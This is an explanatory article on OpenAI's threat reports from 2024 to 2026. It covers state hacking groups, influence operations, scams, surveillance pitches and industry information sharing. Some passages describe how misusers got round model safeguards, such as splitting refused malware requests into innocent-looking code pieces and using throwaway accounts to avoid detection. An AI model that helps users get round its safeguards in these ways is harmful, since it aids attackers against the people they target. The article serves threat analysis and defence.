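# OpenAI's threat reports on malicious use of its models, and what it shares with rivals and governments

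## The first reports, 2024: Microsoft, OpenAI and five state-linked groups

OpenAI has published threat reports since February 2024. A threat report is a company's public account of misuse it found on its own service and how it responded. These reports describe threat actors, people or groups who use a service to attack, deceive or defraud others. In OpenAI's reports, they range from a military hacking unit to gambling spammers. Social media companies and security firms already wrote such reports. Ben Nimmo, OpenAI's principal investigator, said at a public event in June 2026 that OpenAI started its own because people in early 2024 were speculating about how attackers might use AI, and there was no real information on how they actually used it (transcript in OpenAI, 2026). By then, the company had counted 61 operations.

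AI companies can report on malicious use of their models because they see the prompts. A social media platform sees what a fake account posts, while an AI company sees the request behind the post, often in the operator's own language, along with the operator's other requests. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) places the company between "upstream" providers such as email services and "downstream" ones such as social networks. Most threat actors turned to the models after they had set up email addresses and fake accounts but before they had a finished product to release. One Iranian group, Storm-0817, pasted code for unfinished Android spyware into ChatGPT to debug it, which showed OpenAI's staff what the spyware would steal and which web domain its test server used. But the staff cannot follow what operators do with the text outside the chat. When gambling spammers used the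 models to draft private messages to people on X, OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had sent them.

### The joint disclosure of February 14, 2024

The first report came as two blog posts on the same day. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) announced that the company had worked with Microsoft Threat Intelligence, the Microsoft unit that tracks hackers, and had closed the accounts of five groups. It referred readers to Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) for technical detail. The groups' weather-themed names come from Microsoft, and the second word of each name indicates the group's country.

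| Group | State | What its members asked the models for |
|---|---|---|
| Charcoal Typhoon | China | Research on companies and security tools, debugging, scripts, text probably meant for phishing |
| Salmon Typhoon | China | Translations of technical papers, public information on intelligence agencies, coding help, ways to hide processes on a computer |
| Crimson Sandstorm | Iran | Help with app and web code, text probably meant for spear-phishing, ways malware can avoid detection |
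| Emerald Sleet | North Korea | Names of defense experts and organizations in the Asia-Pacific, explanations of known software flaws, simple scripts, phishing drafts |
| Forest Blizzard | Russia | Research on satellite communication protocols and radar imaging, scripting help |

(Phishing is sending messages that trick people into opening a malicious file or giving up a password. Spear-phishing tailors the message to one target.)

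Most of this is routine office work. Microsoft compared Salmon Typhoon's questions to using a search engine, and the model declined when the group asked for potentially malicious code. But Crimson Sandstorm wanted an email to lure prominent feminists to a website the attackers had built. Emerald Sleet, which Microsoft had seen impersonate universities and charities to get information from experts on North Korea, was looking for more such experts. Both companies played down the danger, and OpenAI described the models' help with hacking as "limited, incremental".

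Microsoft said it tracked more than 300 threat actors, 160 of them tied to states, and it already knew digital infrastructure that these five used. It collected activity from that infrastructure and shared it with OpenAI, which could then look for the same actors among its own users and shut them out. Microsoft's attributions (judgments about who is behind an operation, stated with a degree of confidence) were also more specific than OpenAI's. OpenAI wrote "Russia-affiliated", while Microsoft named Unit 26165 of the GRU, Russian military intelligence. Microsoft also assessed Crimson Sandstorm as connected to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. It sorted the requests into nine categories, such as "LLM-informed reconnaissance", and proposed them for MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques that defenders use to describe attacks in the same terms.

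The companies gave outsiders little evidence with which to check the report. Neither said how many accounts it had closed, quoted an actual prompt, or published new indicators, the technical traces (such as a web domain or account name) that let others recognize the same actor. OpenAI also gave no grounds of its own for tying any account to a government, so readers had to rely almost entirely on Microsoft's tracking.

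In the same post, OpenAI announced a four-part approach. It would monitor for state-affiliated actors and disrupt them by closing accounts or limiting access. It would exchange information "regularly" with industry partners and other stakeholders about such actors' use of AI. It would apply lessons from each case to the safeguards on its models. And it would continue to inform the public, "when warranted", about the nature and extent of the misuse it detected and about its response. OpenAI did not say what would make a disclosure warranted, leaving the decision to itself. Microsoft published its own principles that day and qualified its promise of transparency in a similar way, with "as appropriate".

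### How investigators build a case

In 2024, the first lead in a case often came from outside OpenAI. Of the eleven cases in its October 2024 update, four began with internal investigation and seven with outside leads. Those leads were tips from an unnamed "credible source", published research by Microsoft, Meta and Clemson University, and press coverage. All three hacking cases in the update began with a tip.

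Internal detection is hard because the prompts look ordinary. In Nimmo's example, a voter asks for a tweet in support of a candidate, which is fine, and somebody associated with Chinese law enforcement asks for almost the same tweet and has a fake American account post it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) calls this the "gray zone". Investigators resolve such cases by looking at behavior around the prompt, such as the language the user writes in, the time zone, and what else the user reveals about himself. AI agents now do the first pass. Nimmo's colleague Albert Zhang told the OpenAI audience in 2026 that his agents sort through data while he sleeps, so he might start the morning with five possible cases to review.

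Human investigators then take over. They have to argue against their own suspicion by testing whether the user could simply be commenting on his own country's politics for his own reasons. They present the evidence to colleagues and need internal approval before they act. They drop some cases partway through. This account comes from the investigators themselves, and no outsider observes the approvals.

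OpenAI then attributes the activity, much more firmly in some cases than in others. It has named a company in one case and gone no further than "individuals from Russia" in another. In a third, it wrote only that the accounts appeared to belong to CyberAv3ngers, a group that public reporting ties to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It based that judgment on a credible source it did not identify, so outsiders cannot test it.

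The ban itself can affect activity well beyond ChatGPT. In June 2024 OpenAI cut off a network it called A2Z, whose operators used its models to write profiles, analyze posts and draft replies in many languages, often praising Azerbaijan's government. Investigators had found about 150 of the network's accounts on X and Facebook. These accounts stopped posting for roughly ten weeks. Some resumed in late August, and a few of the new posts appeared to be AI-generated, though not by OpenAI's models.

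Investigators also search the internet for the text that the banned users generated. A match with a public post or website turns a suspicious chat log into evidence of an operation. Others can partly check this evidence by looking up the post or website, if it is still online. They can then investigate further using only publicly visible material, which is called open-source investigation. But OpenAI keeps the prompts and the generated originals, so readers have to take the company's word that the generated text matches what was posted.

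### The Breakout Scale

The last step is to rate how far the operation spread. OpenAI uses a scale that Nimmo devised before the 2020 US election, when he worked at Graphika, a firm that studies social media. He went on to Meta and joined OpenAI in February 2024. Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale*, sorts operations by whether they move between platforms and whether they move between communities:

1. The operation spreads within one community on one platform.
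2. It spreads in one community across several platforms, or in several communities on one platform.
3. It spreads across several social media platforms and reaches several communities.
4. It leaves social media altogether, and mainstream media amplify it.
5. Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it.
6. It triggers a policy response or some other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

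The scale is appealing because researchers can apply it as soon as they find an operation, using data that others can also see, without guessing whether the operation changed anyone's mind. A Category 2 rating therefore describes how far an operation spread and does not directly measure persuasion.

Some of Nimmo's peers were uneasy about an OpenAI employee grading the harm done with OpenAI's product. "He has certain incentives to downplay the impact," Darren Linvill, who studies disinformation at Clemson University, said in a 2024 profile of Nimmo in the Sun Journal. Linvill or anyone else could redo a rating based on public counts of likes and replies, so the concern applies more to what the scale leaves out. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 paper, argues that the scale suits operations meant to go viral but has limits when applied to others.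 A good example from OpenAI's own files is an operation it called Tort Report, which generated complaints that seemed designed for reporting posts by independent Vietnamese media to Facebook and YouTube. If the aim was to get those posts removed, the operation could have fully succeeded without an audience.

### Five influence operations, May 2024

OpenAI's second report, *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024), by Nimmo, moved from hacking to propaganda. It covers five covert influence operations, which are attempts to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind them. It is much fuller than the February post, with screenshots of public posts and, for several of the cases, lists of web domains.

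Two of the operations were Russian. One was new, and Nimmo named it Bad Grammar for its poor English. Its operators posted political comments on the messaging app Telegram, and some included the model's refusal messages, which revealed that they were AI-generated. The other was Doppelganger, a long-running campaign against Western support for Ukraine. On the humor site 9GAG, its typical post drew 5 to 10 upvotes, mostly from its own accounts, and up to 200 downvotes. On X, its posts had around 1,000 shares but no likes or replies, so OpenAI judged that the shares were fake too.

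The Chinese operation, Spamouflage, used the models to debug code for a website that listed overseas critics of the Chinese government as "traitors", and to write every comment in a staged conversation attacking the dissident Cai Xia. The Iranian operation, the International Union of Virtual Media, used them to write and proofread articles for its website, and once published a model's reply to its request as two article tags.

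The fifth operation was run by STOIC, a political campaign company in Israel. It used the models to write articles and comments for fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook and X, and to invent personas by age, gender and location. Its themes were the Gaza war, Qatari investment in the United States, pro-Palestinian protests on American campuses and, in Hebrew, praise for Israel's Histadrut trade unions. In May 2024 it began producing content about the Indian elections that attacked the ruling BJP, and OpenAI stopped that activity within 24 hours. STOIC also asked the models for personal information about Israelis who had commented on the Histadrut, but they refused to supply it. OpenAI nicknamed the operation Zero Zeno, after the first Stoic philosopher and the operation's lack of an audience. For example, a YouTube channel for its Canadian campaign had one video and no views.

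STOIC is the best corroborated case of the year. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, which Nimmo had co-founded, had exposed part of the network in March using public posts. Meta traced it to the same firm from its own data, so the attribution does not depend on OpenAI alone. Meta banned STOIC and sent it a cease-and-desist demand, as TechSpot reported. According to Silicon UK's *Meta Finds Facebook Propaganda Network Using Generative AI*, the fake accounts had about 500 followers on Facebook and 2,000 on Instagram. The engagement figures are less certain than the attribution, as OpenAI acknowledged, because Meta and X had disabled many of the accounts before anyone counted.

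Bad Grammar got a 1 on the Breakout Scale and the other four a 2.

### Storm-2035 and the October update

In August the lead again came from Microsoft. Its *Iran steps into US election 2024 with cyber-enabled influence operations* (2024), published on August 9, described an Iranian network that the company called Storm-2035. The network ran four sham news sites, according to Nextgov's *Iran is accelerating US election influence operations, Microsoft research says* (2024). A week later, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024) that it had banned the ChatGPT accounts behind the operation. It listed five websites, some posing as progressive and some as conservative, plus a dozen accounts on X and one on Instagram. The operators wrote long articles for the sites and short comments for the accounts, partly by asking the model to reword other people's posts.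 OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of Category 2 and shared what it knew with government, campaign and industry contacts.

OpenAI used the prompts to connect the websites Microsoft had found to an Iranian network that had posed as supporters of Scottish independence and that Meta had taken down years earlier. Nobody had publicly made this connection before. OpenAI saw the same users writing for both, and Meta confirmed that the Instagram account belonged to its old case. (OpenAI's October report dates Meta's takedown to 2021 on one page and to December 2022 on another; the Meta report it links to covers December 2021.) One of the users asked ChatGPT for an article boasting that Microsoft's exposure of the operation proved that Iran's cyber operations had more impact than Russia's or China's. The operation continued after the ban, and OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) records that the company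 banned it again that year.

The October update also describes an attack on OpenAI itself. A suspected Chinese group, SweetSpecter, posed as a ChatGPT user with a technical problem and emailed OpenAI staff a file called "some problems.zip" that carried spyware. Security filters stopped the emails from reaching corporate inboxes. Investigators traced the attackers' infrastructure to a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that the same people had used to ask about software flaws and about attachment names that would not get blocked. CyberAv3ngers sought default passwords for industrial control equipment, the weakness it had often exploited in attacks on water systems and similar targets.

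Two cases reached Category 3. Stop News, a Russian operation probably run by a marketing company, had persuaded organizations including a school in Wales and a church in Yorkshire to form "information partnerships" with its fake British news sites. The other case, a hoax, was rated higher. Someone, probably in the United States, posted a made-up error message on X that made an account look like a Russian bot whose ChatGPT credits had run out. The post was retweeted thousands of times and drew press inquiries. OpenAI's models had not written the message.

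OpenAI said it had disrupted "more than 20 operations and deceptive networks" since the start of 2024, and called the eleven in the update a sample. Those eleven, the five groups from February and the five operations from May make 21 published cases. OpenAI's total could therefore include few cases beyond the published ones, and readers can't tell from it how many others there were.

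## What the reports showed from 2025 to February 2026

OpenAI published three more threat reports in 2025, in February, June and October. Between February 2024 and October 2025, it "disrupted and reported" over 40 networks, a total that covers only the networks it wrote about. The June report described ten cases, four of them likely Chinese in origin. Most of the 2024 cases had involved hacking or propaganda, and the 2025 reports added surveillance tools, fake job applicants and organized scams.

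### Surveillance tools and fake job applicants

OpenAI's February 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, first describes a group of accounts that OpenAI named Peer Review, whose users probably worked from China. They had ChatGPT write sales pitches for a program that would read posts on X, Facebook, Reddit and other platforms, pick out calls to protest about human rights in China, and pass them to the Chinese authorities. They also had it proofread claims that such findings had been sent to Chinese embassies and to agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom.

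Someone used one of the accounts to debug the program's code, which mostly used Llama 3.1, a model that Meta lets anyone download. OpenAI therefore saw the advertising and some of the code but never saw the program running, and it could not confirm that anyone had used it. Banning the accounts would not have stopped the program, because it did not run on OpenAI's models.

The October report describes two similar cases. One user wanted promotional material for a social media "probe", supposedly for a government client, that would scan for political, ethnic and religious content. Another wanted a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model", which would compare transport bookings with police records to warn when certain people connected with the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China, were traveling. OpenAI could not establish whether either system existed. It thought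 the users were individuals acting on their own initiative, and called the evidence a "limited snapshot".

The February and June reports both describe the fake job applicants. In the February cases, users had ChatGPT write résumés tailored to particular job listings, invent references, and answer interview questions. Once hired, they used it to do the work and to make up excuses for avoiding video calls or for logging in from the wrong country. By June they were partly automating the résumés and recruiting people in the United States to receive company laptops, which others would then operate remotely. OpenAI could not determine where these users were. It linked them to North Korea only because their behavior resembled that of workers in schemes that others had publicly attributed to that country.

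### Scams: the ping, the zing and the sting

One of OpenAI's investigators received a text message offering high pay for trivial online work. OpenAI traced the scam to ChatGPT accounts, probably in Cambodia, and named it "Wrong Number". The scammers offered more than $5 for a single "like" on TikTok, though online sellers charge under $10 for a thousand. In its June 2025 report, OpenAI used the case to describe three stages of such scams: the "ping", when scammers make cold contact; the "zing", when they stir up a strong emotion such as greed, fear or affection; and the "sting", when they take the money.

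OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the February 2026 report, follows the pattern through Operation "Date Bait", a scam on Indonesian men that very likely originated in Cambodia:

- **Ping.** The scammers had ChatGPT write advertisements for a fake dating and escort service called Klub Romantis. They paid to show these on social media to men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The ads led to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which asked the man what kind of woman and relationship he wanted and sent him on to Telegram.
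- **Zing.** The conversation there became romantic and sexual. The man was now on a fake dating platform, with profiles of "available girls" and a feed congratulating imaginary clients on their prizes. A "mentor", using ChatGPT to write and translate messages, then pressed him to complete a series of "missions". Each cost more than the last, and he might be paying for a VIP card or a hotel deposit.
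- **Sting.** The scammers invented a final fee, which they called the "kill". One letter demanded 20.5 million rupiah to correct a data error. (OpenAI's caption converts this to $12,000, but it is closer to $1,200.) When a victim had sent all he could, they blocked him.

The scammers also used ChatGPT for office work. It translated between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff, and wrote daily reports that listed each target with his estimated "kill" value. Some users gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked for tax advice.

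The case gives a remarkably detailed view of a criminal business, but the figures are uncertain. OpenAI first estimates that the network was "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month". In its assessment of impact, it says more cautiously that the scammers' messages suggest they were talking to hundreds of targets at a time, who may not all have lost money, and taking in thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify this.

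There is better outside evidence for "False Witness", another scam from Cambodia in the same report. Its operators posed as lawyers and as the FBI's internet crime unit, and offered to recover money that people had lost to earlier scams. The FBI and at least one of the law firms they impersonated had issued public warnings about it.

OpenAI also argues that its models protect people from fraud. In its October 2025 report, it estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them. The report includes no calculation for the estimate, and the number of uses is a poor measure of money lost or saved, because one scammer can use a single conversation to rob several people.

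### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

The longest case in the February 2026 report concerns one ChatGPT account, which OpenAI linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. OpenAI did not explain how it identified that person.

In mid-October 2025 the user asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who had criticized China's human rights record in Inner Mongolia and became Japan's first female prime minister. Under the six-part plan, the operators would amplify negative comments about her, attack her position on immigration, stir up anger over the cost of living, accuse her of far-right leanings, direct resentment at American tariffs, and post cheerful comments about life in Inner Mongolia. For the immigration part, the user suggested sending complaints to Japanese politicians from fake email accounts in the names of foreign residents. The model refused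 to help.

At the end of the month, the same user asked the model to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. Only the Inner Mongolia part was missing. The refusal had not prevented the campaign, which seems to have gone ahead without ChatGPT, and the user had not immediately lost the account.

The status report named hashtags that the operators had launched, including one that means "right-wing symbiont". Investigators found that hashtag on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv, in posts starting in late October. It accompanied memes about Takaichi's supposed far-right connections and about tariffs. In November, accounts posting the same memes adopted a more natural Japanese wording of the hashtag, and one YouTube channel used both versions. None of that channel's videos on the theme had more than four views, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108.

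This match is good evidence that the user knew about a real operation. The hashtag was rare, and the user described it in a private document at about the time it appeared in public. The same account also edited reports on a much larger program of "cyber special operations" against critics of the Chinese government. Here the evidence is uneven:

| What the user claimed | What investigators found |
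|---|---|
| Operators launched the anti-Takaichi campaign with a particular hashtag | The hashtag and matching memes on several platforms |
| They built a website exposing over 20 dissidents, called a "pro-Japan exhibition hall" | A site with exactly that phrase as its logo, which OpenAI had linked to Spamouflage in 2024 |
| They spread a fake obituary of the dissident Jie Lijian | An X account that posted one in August 2023, and a Voice of America report on the rumor |
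| They got the X account of a critic, Hui Bo, restricted and created lookalikes | A restricted account and several lookalikes, but no proof of who caused the restriction |
| 300 operators worked on this in one province | No independent evidence |
| One unit made over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and under 150 drew more than 300 shares or comments | No way to check the totals |
| Operators disguised as US immigration officials warned a dissident to keep quiet | No independent evidence |

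The older matches are weaker evidence than the hashtag, because anyone could have read about the fake obituary in the press. But they fit with other public evidence. In 2023 the US Justice Department accused Chinese police officers of using fake accounts to harass dissidents abroad.

The staffing figure deserves more suspicion, because somebody reporting to superiors has a reason to make the operation sound large and busy. The same motive makes it more believable that at most 0.3 percent of the posts got more than 300 shares or comments, since that figure is embarrassing. OpenAI concluded that the wider effort appeared to involve at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, which is plausible but depends heavily on one user's paperwork.

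The program may have caused harm despite low engagement. The user described operators targeting dissidents' families and mental health, and wrote that officers might make false accusations to a suspect's landlord or employer. A few messages can frighten someone, and public view counts don't measure that effect.

### Does AI-written text spread further?

Operation "Fish Food", from the same report, comes close to a natural experiment on this. A user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian media network with about 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel, had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt. Investigators found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. Their view counts ranged from 57 to over 150,000.

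The first of those accounts had over 600,000 followers, and the other had 827. OpenAI concluded that the size of the account probably mattered more than the use of AI to write the text. This seems right, as all six tweets came from the same model and the same request. The larger account had about 700 times as many followers but got about 2,600 times as many views, so it also got more views per follower.

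But this is only one batch, and the tweets were not identical. More importantly, there were no human-written tweets for comparison, so the case can't show whether AI text does better or worse than what a person would have written for the same account. It does show that AI text does not attract an audience by itself. The case also leaves out the cost of producing posts. If a model lets one employee supply dozens of accounts in several languages, the operation could gain reach even if no single post is more persuasive.

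Audience size also does not fully explain how many views a video gets. The Russian operation Stop News returned in 2025 with an AI-generated newsreader on a TikTok channel with about 1,900 followers. According to OpenAI, one of the channel's videos got 63,300 views and another got 87. The followers were roughly the same people, so something else must have made the difference, perhaps the topic or TikTok's recommendations.

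Stop News also shows that a rating can be wrong. OpenAI rated it Category 3 in 2024, largely because of its "information partnerships" with British organizations. VIGINUM, the French agency that investigates foreign online interference, and other researchers later found that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had exploited flaws in the organizations' websites to add material without permission. Outsiders could discover this because the websites were public. OpenAI lowered the rating to Category 2 in October 2025.

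The operations that OpenAI rated highest in this period earned their ratings by placing articles in news outlets. In "Sponsored Discontent", from February 2025, a likely Chinese user had ChatGPT translate and expand articles critical of the United States, which then ran in newspapers in Peru, Mexico and Ecuador. At least one carried a "sponsored" label. In "No Bell", which OpenAI investigated after a lead from Meta, a user probably in Russia supplied articles to African news sites. Many ran under the name of Dr. Manuel Godsin, a scholar who does not seem to exist. OpenAI rated both operations Category 4, for breakout into mainstream media, with "No Bell" at the low end. That category can include both an advertisement that nobody reads and a story that editors picked up because their readers were talking about it.

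### Do the models give attackers new abilities?

In February 2024 OpenAI described its models' help with hacking as "limited, incremental". It came to much the same conclusion in each of the 2025 reports. In February, it found that accounts potentially tied to North Korean hackers had received refusals or answers without any "novel capability". In June, it reported that users connected to two Chinese hacking groups had gotten help with scripts for guessing passwords and scanning servers, but again found nothing the users could not have obtained from public sources. In October, it saw no evidence of "novel offensive capabilities". Michael Flossman, who leads its threat intelligence engineering team, told reporters that every case showed "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities", according to Scripps News.

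The individual cases offer limited support for this. One Chinese-speaking group in the October report wrote phishing emails in several languages and built hacking tools. Its members discussed the details of encrypting their malware's traffic but used a simple key that never changed. After a Russian-speaking user's direct requests for malware were refused, the user asked for innocent-looking pieces of code instead and probably assembled them elsewhere.

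But "novel" is a demanding standard, because OpenAI compares what the model supplied with what is already publicly available. By that measure, a beginner who could never have put the public material together gains nothing novel, even if the model helps him produce working malware. An experienced attacker who finishes a month's work in a day gains nothing novel either, though he can now attack many more people. OpenAI does report time savings like these, including ready-to-send phishing emails and faster debugging, but counts them as efficiency gains.

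The evidence is also limited to accounts that OpenAI caught. In the June case "ScopeCreep", OpenAI caught a Russian-speaking malware author even though he used temporary email addresses and abandoned each account after one conversation about one small improvement. Nobody knows how many users escaped detection by being more careful, and the people best able to exploit a model may also be the best at hiding.

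Even when investigators catch an attacker, they see only part of the work. The Chinese-speaking phishing group was looking into automating its attacks with DeepSeek, a Chinese model, where OpenAI could not see its activity. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reported Ben Nimmo's comment that because attackers use several models, investigators get "just a glimpse" of how they use any one of them. To measure what a model adds, researchers would have to compare similar attackers with and without it, which they cannot do from records of banned accounts alone.

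A month after the October report, Anthropic announced that hackers possibly connected to the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, for an AI-powered espionage campaign, according to Parameter. The announcement is consistent with OpenAI's finding, which was about its own models, but it shows why that finding should not be applied to AI in general.

OpenAI's warnings about its models became much stronger in December 2025, when it said that upcoming ones would probably pose a "high" cybersecurity risk, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). GPT-5 had scored 27 percent in August on capture-the-flag challenges, in which players break into practice systems, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent in November. Liska, an outside analyst, told SC Media that organizations following best security practices could still handle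 the threats, though he added that this might change.

In April 2026, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) stated that malicious actors were using AI to "scale attacks, lower barriers to entry, and increase sophistication". This statement is about AI generally, so it does not withdraw OpenAI's earlier finding about its own models. But the test for "novel" capabilities leaves out gains such as lower barriers to entry.

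The models then improved a great deal. In August OpenAI launched GPT-5.6-Cyber, which can find and exploit software vulnerabilities and refuses fewer high-risk requests (OECD, 2026, *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber, Raising Dual-Use AI Cybersecurity Risks*). In September it rated its Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity. That level applies when a model can independently find and exploit zero-days, flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about, across many well-defended systems (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI's Astra Crosses 'Critical' Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days*). OpenAI limited Astra's most powerful hacking tools to a small group of testers (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*). In November OpenAI released *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a model for security researchers that finds exploitable flaws and develops fixes.

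These announcements deal mainly with what the models can do and who may use them, not with what hackers have done. The February 2026 threat report has no hacking cases, so the October 2025 finding was still the latest on hackers' use of OpenAI's models, and it predates all the models in these announcements. Hackers may have gained little from the ChatGPT of 2025, but that is weak evidence of what they could do with a model that finds unknown flaws on its own.

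## What OpenAI shares with rivals, platforms and governments

OpenAI can close a scammer's ChatGPT account, but it can't take down his website or delete his Facebook profile. In its February 2025 threat report, OpenAI argued that its findings are therefore most useful when it shares them with companies that can do these things, such as hosting firms, software developers and social media platforms, and with open-source researchers.

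One case in the report strongly supports this argument. People possibly connected to North Korea had ChatGPT debug code containing web addresses where they kept malicious programs, which security companies did not yet know about. OpenAI removed identifying details and submitted the addresses to an online scanning service, and a number of security companies now reliably detect the programs. This protected people who had never heard of the case, and OpenAI did not have to name anyone.

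What OpenAI passes on can be an indicator, such as those web addresses, a description of an actor's methods, or a user's identity. A malware address exposes hardly anything about ordinary users, while a name can bring police to someone's door. OpenAI's public statements are clearest about indicators and methods:

| Recipient | What OpenAI says it passes on | What those statements leave out |
|---|---|---|
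| Social media companies and other "industry peers" | Indicators and findings from investigations | Usually, which companies received them and what they did |
| Security vendors | Malware addresses without identifying details | Which scanning service it used |
| Rival AI developers | Information about attempts to copy its models | The evidence for naming a culprit |
| Governments, in propaganda and fraud cases | "Information" or "insights" | Which agencies, and whether they receive users' names |
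| Police, in cases of possible violence | The user's account | How many users it refers |

### Leads to and from Meta

OpenAI's exchanges with Meta are among the few where what each side shared is public. In late 2024 OpenAI banned accounts that were translating and writing messages for a romance scam on Facebook, Instagram, X and LINE. It shared its findings with other companies. Meta investigated and reported that the activity appeared to come from a "newly stood up scam compound in Cambodia". Meta also sent OpenAI leads, one of which prompted OpenAI to ban accounts possibly connected to a different Cambodian scam.

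OpenAI's investigation of Operation "No Bell", in which a user probably in Russia supplied articles to African news sites, also began with a lead from Meta. An outside lead is especially valuable here because a request for an article about African politics looks ordinary.

The drawback is that what OpenAI finds depends partly on who sends it leads. If a platform shares nothing, OpenAI is less likely to notice operations there, however large.

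OpenAI describes most of its other exchanges in only a few words. In May 2024 it said it had shared "detailed threat indicators with industry peers" (*Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*, 2024). That November it disrupted an operation that targeted Ghana's presidential election on Facebook, Instagram, X, YouTube and TikTok, and again "shared information with our industry peers". SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI had also shared its October 2025 findings with industry partners. Readers can't tell from these descriptions whether TikTok, for example, received any information or removed any accounts.

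### Rivals and the Frontier Model Forum

OpenAI has a more formal arrangement with its competitors through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body it founded in 2023 with Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Amazon and Meta have since joined. In March 2025 the Forum announced a voluntary agreement on sharing sensitive information, and all six members now take part, as its director told Congress (Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*).

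The agreement covers three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* describes:

- **Vulnerabilities:** flaws in the models themselves, including jailbreaks, which are ways to get around a model's safeguards.
- **Threats:** attempts to break into or manipulate advanced models, including details of possible threat actors.
- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

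The Forum reports that members have exchanged information about security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. Most of the cases in OpenAI's threat reports do not fit neatly into these categories, because a romance scammer is not attacking the model and a propagandist who wants seven tweets needs no dangerous capability. A scammer who loses his ChatGPT account can open one with a competitor the same day, and the Forum's agreement does not obviously provide for sharing information about him. OpenAI may tell Anthropic or Google about such people through other channels, since "industry peers" could include them.

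By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), which relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. Adversarial distillation is the use of one company's model outputs, without permission, to train a competing model, and it directly affects the members' business. Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) explained that companies also use distillation to make small, cheap versions of their own models, and academics use it in research. The dispute is about competitors who distill models in breach of the terms of service.

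Sharing makes sense here because people copying a model can spread their requests over thousands of accounts and several companies, so each company sees only part of the campaign. If OpenAI tells Google which networks the accounts came from, Google can look for customers of its own using the same networks.

### How far antitrust law gets in the way

The companies' lawyers worry that such cooperation could break antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, told the Senate that companies share some information about distillation under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. She understood from private conversations that their legal departments advise them to limit this sharing. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes Meserole's testimony that the Forum's members "have not had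 a conversation about how to counter" distillation. Even discussing how to identify it had required caution.

This helps explain how Bloomberg could describe the companies as uniting while Just Security complained that they were not working together to stop the copying. The companies can share information about what an attack looks like, but agreeing on how to respond is legally riskier. If OpenAI and Google agreed to give only trusted partners access to their new models for the first few months, they might delay copying. But that would also be an agreement between competitors to restrict supply, and courts may treat such agreements as illegal whatever their purpose.

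It is hard to tell how much of the hesitation comes from the law. Neither Toner nor Just Security cites an AI company that regulators have pursued for sharing threat information. Just Security's article also acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may limit cooperation, and its writers have a stake in the matter because they developed a legislative proposal on it. Still, legal uncertainty alone can stop an engineer from calling a counterpart at another company. In late 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which company lawyers had been able to rely on.

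Cybersecurity offers a precedent for fixing this. In 2014 the same two agencies announced that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. Companies remained unsure, so Congress wrote the protection into the 2015 act. Just Security considers that act too narrow for the new AI risks. The act was also close to expiring in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

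On July 23, 2026, a bipartisan group of two senators and two representatives introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. It would protect companies that share information or coordinate a delay in releasing a model to address listed AI security risks. The list includes distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran if it seriously threatens national security. If sued, a company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address those risks. Companies would also have to notify the Justice Department before a coordinated delay. The list does not include ordinary fraud and propaganda, so the bill would do little for most of the sharing that OpenAI describes in its threat reports.

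OpenAI favors more coordination. Just Security counts it among the companies that have asked the government to act, suggesting that antitrust concerns hold them back. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for "collective action among frontier labs" and for government measures that make monitoring and coordination easier. That proposal is mainly about controlling the pace of AI development, and it is much harder to justify than an exchange of malware addresses because an agreement on pace could also protect the leading companies from competition.

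The US government's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, proposed another route, an information-sharing center for AI security threats led by the Department of Homeland Security. The center's current status is unclear, and the White House has since promoted other bodies. In July 2026 it announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information about software vulnerabilities (Claims Journal, *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026). Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) reported that CISA, Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency, was missing from the White House's AI task force in November. Experts told Geller that the task force could struggle to work with operators of critical infrastructure without CISA.

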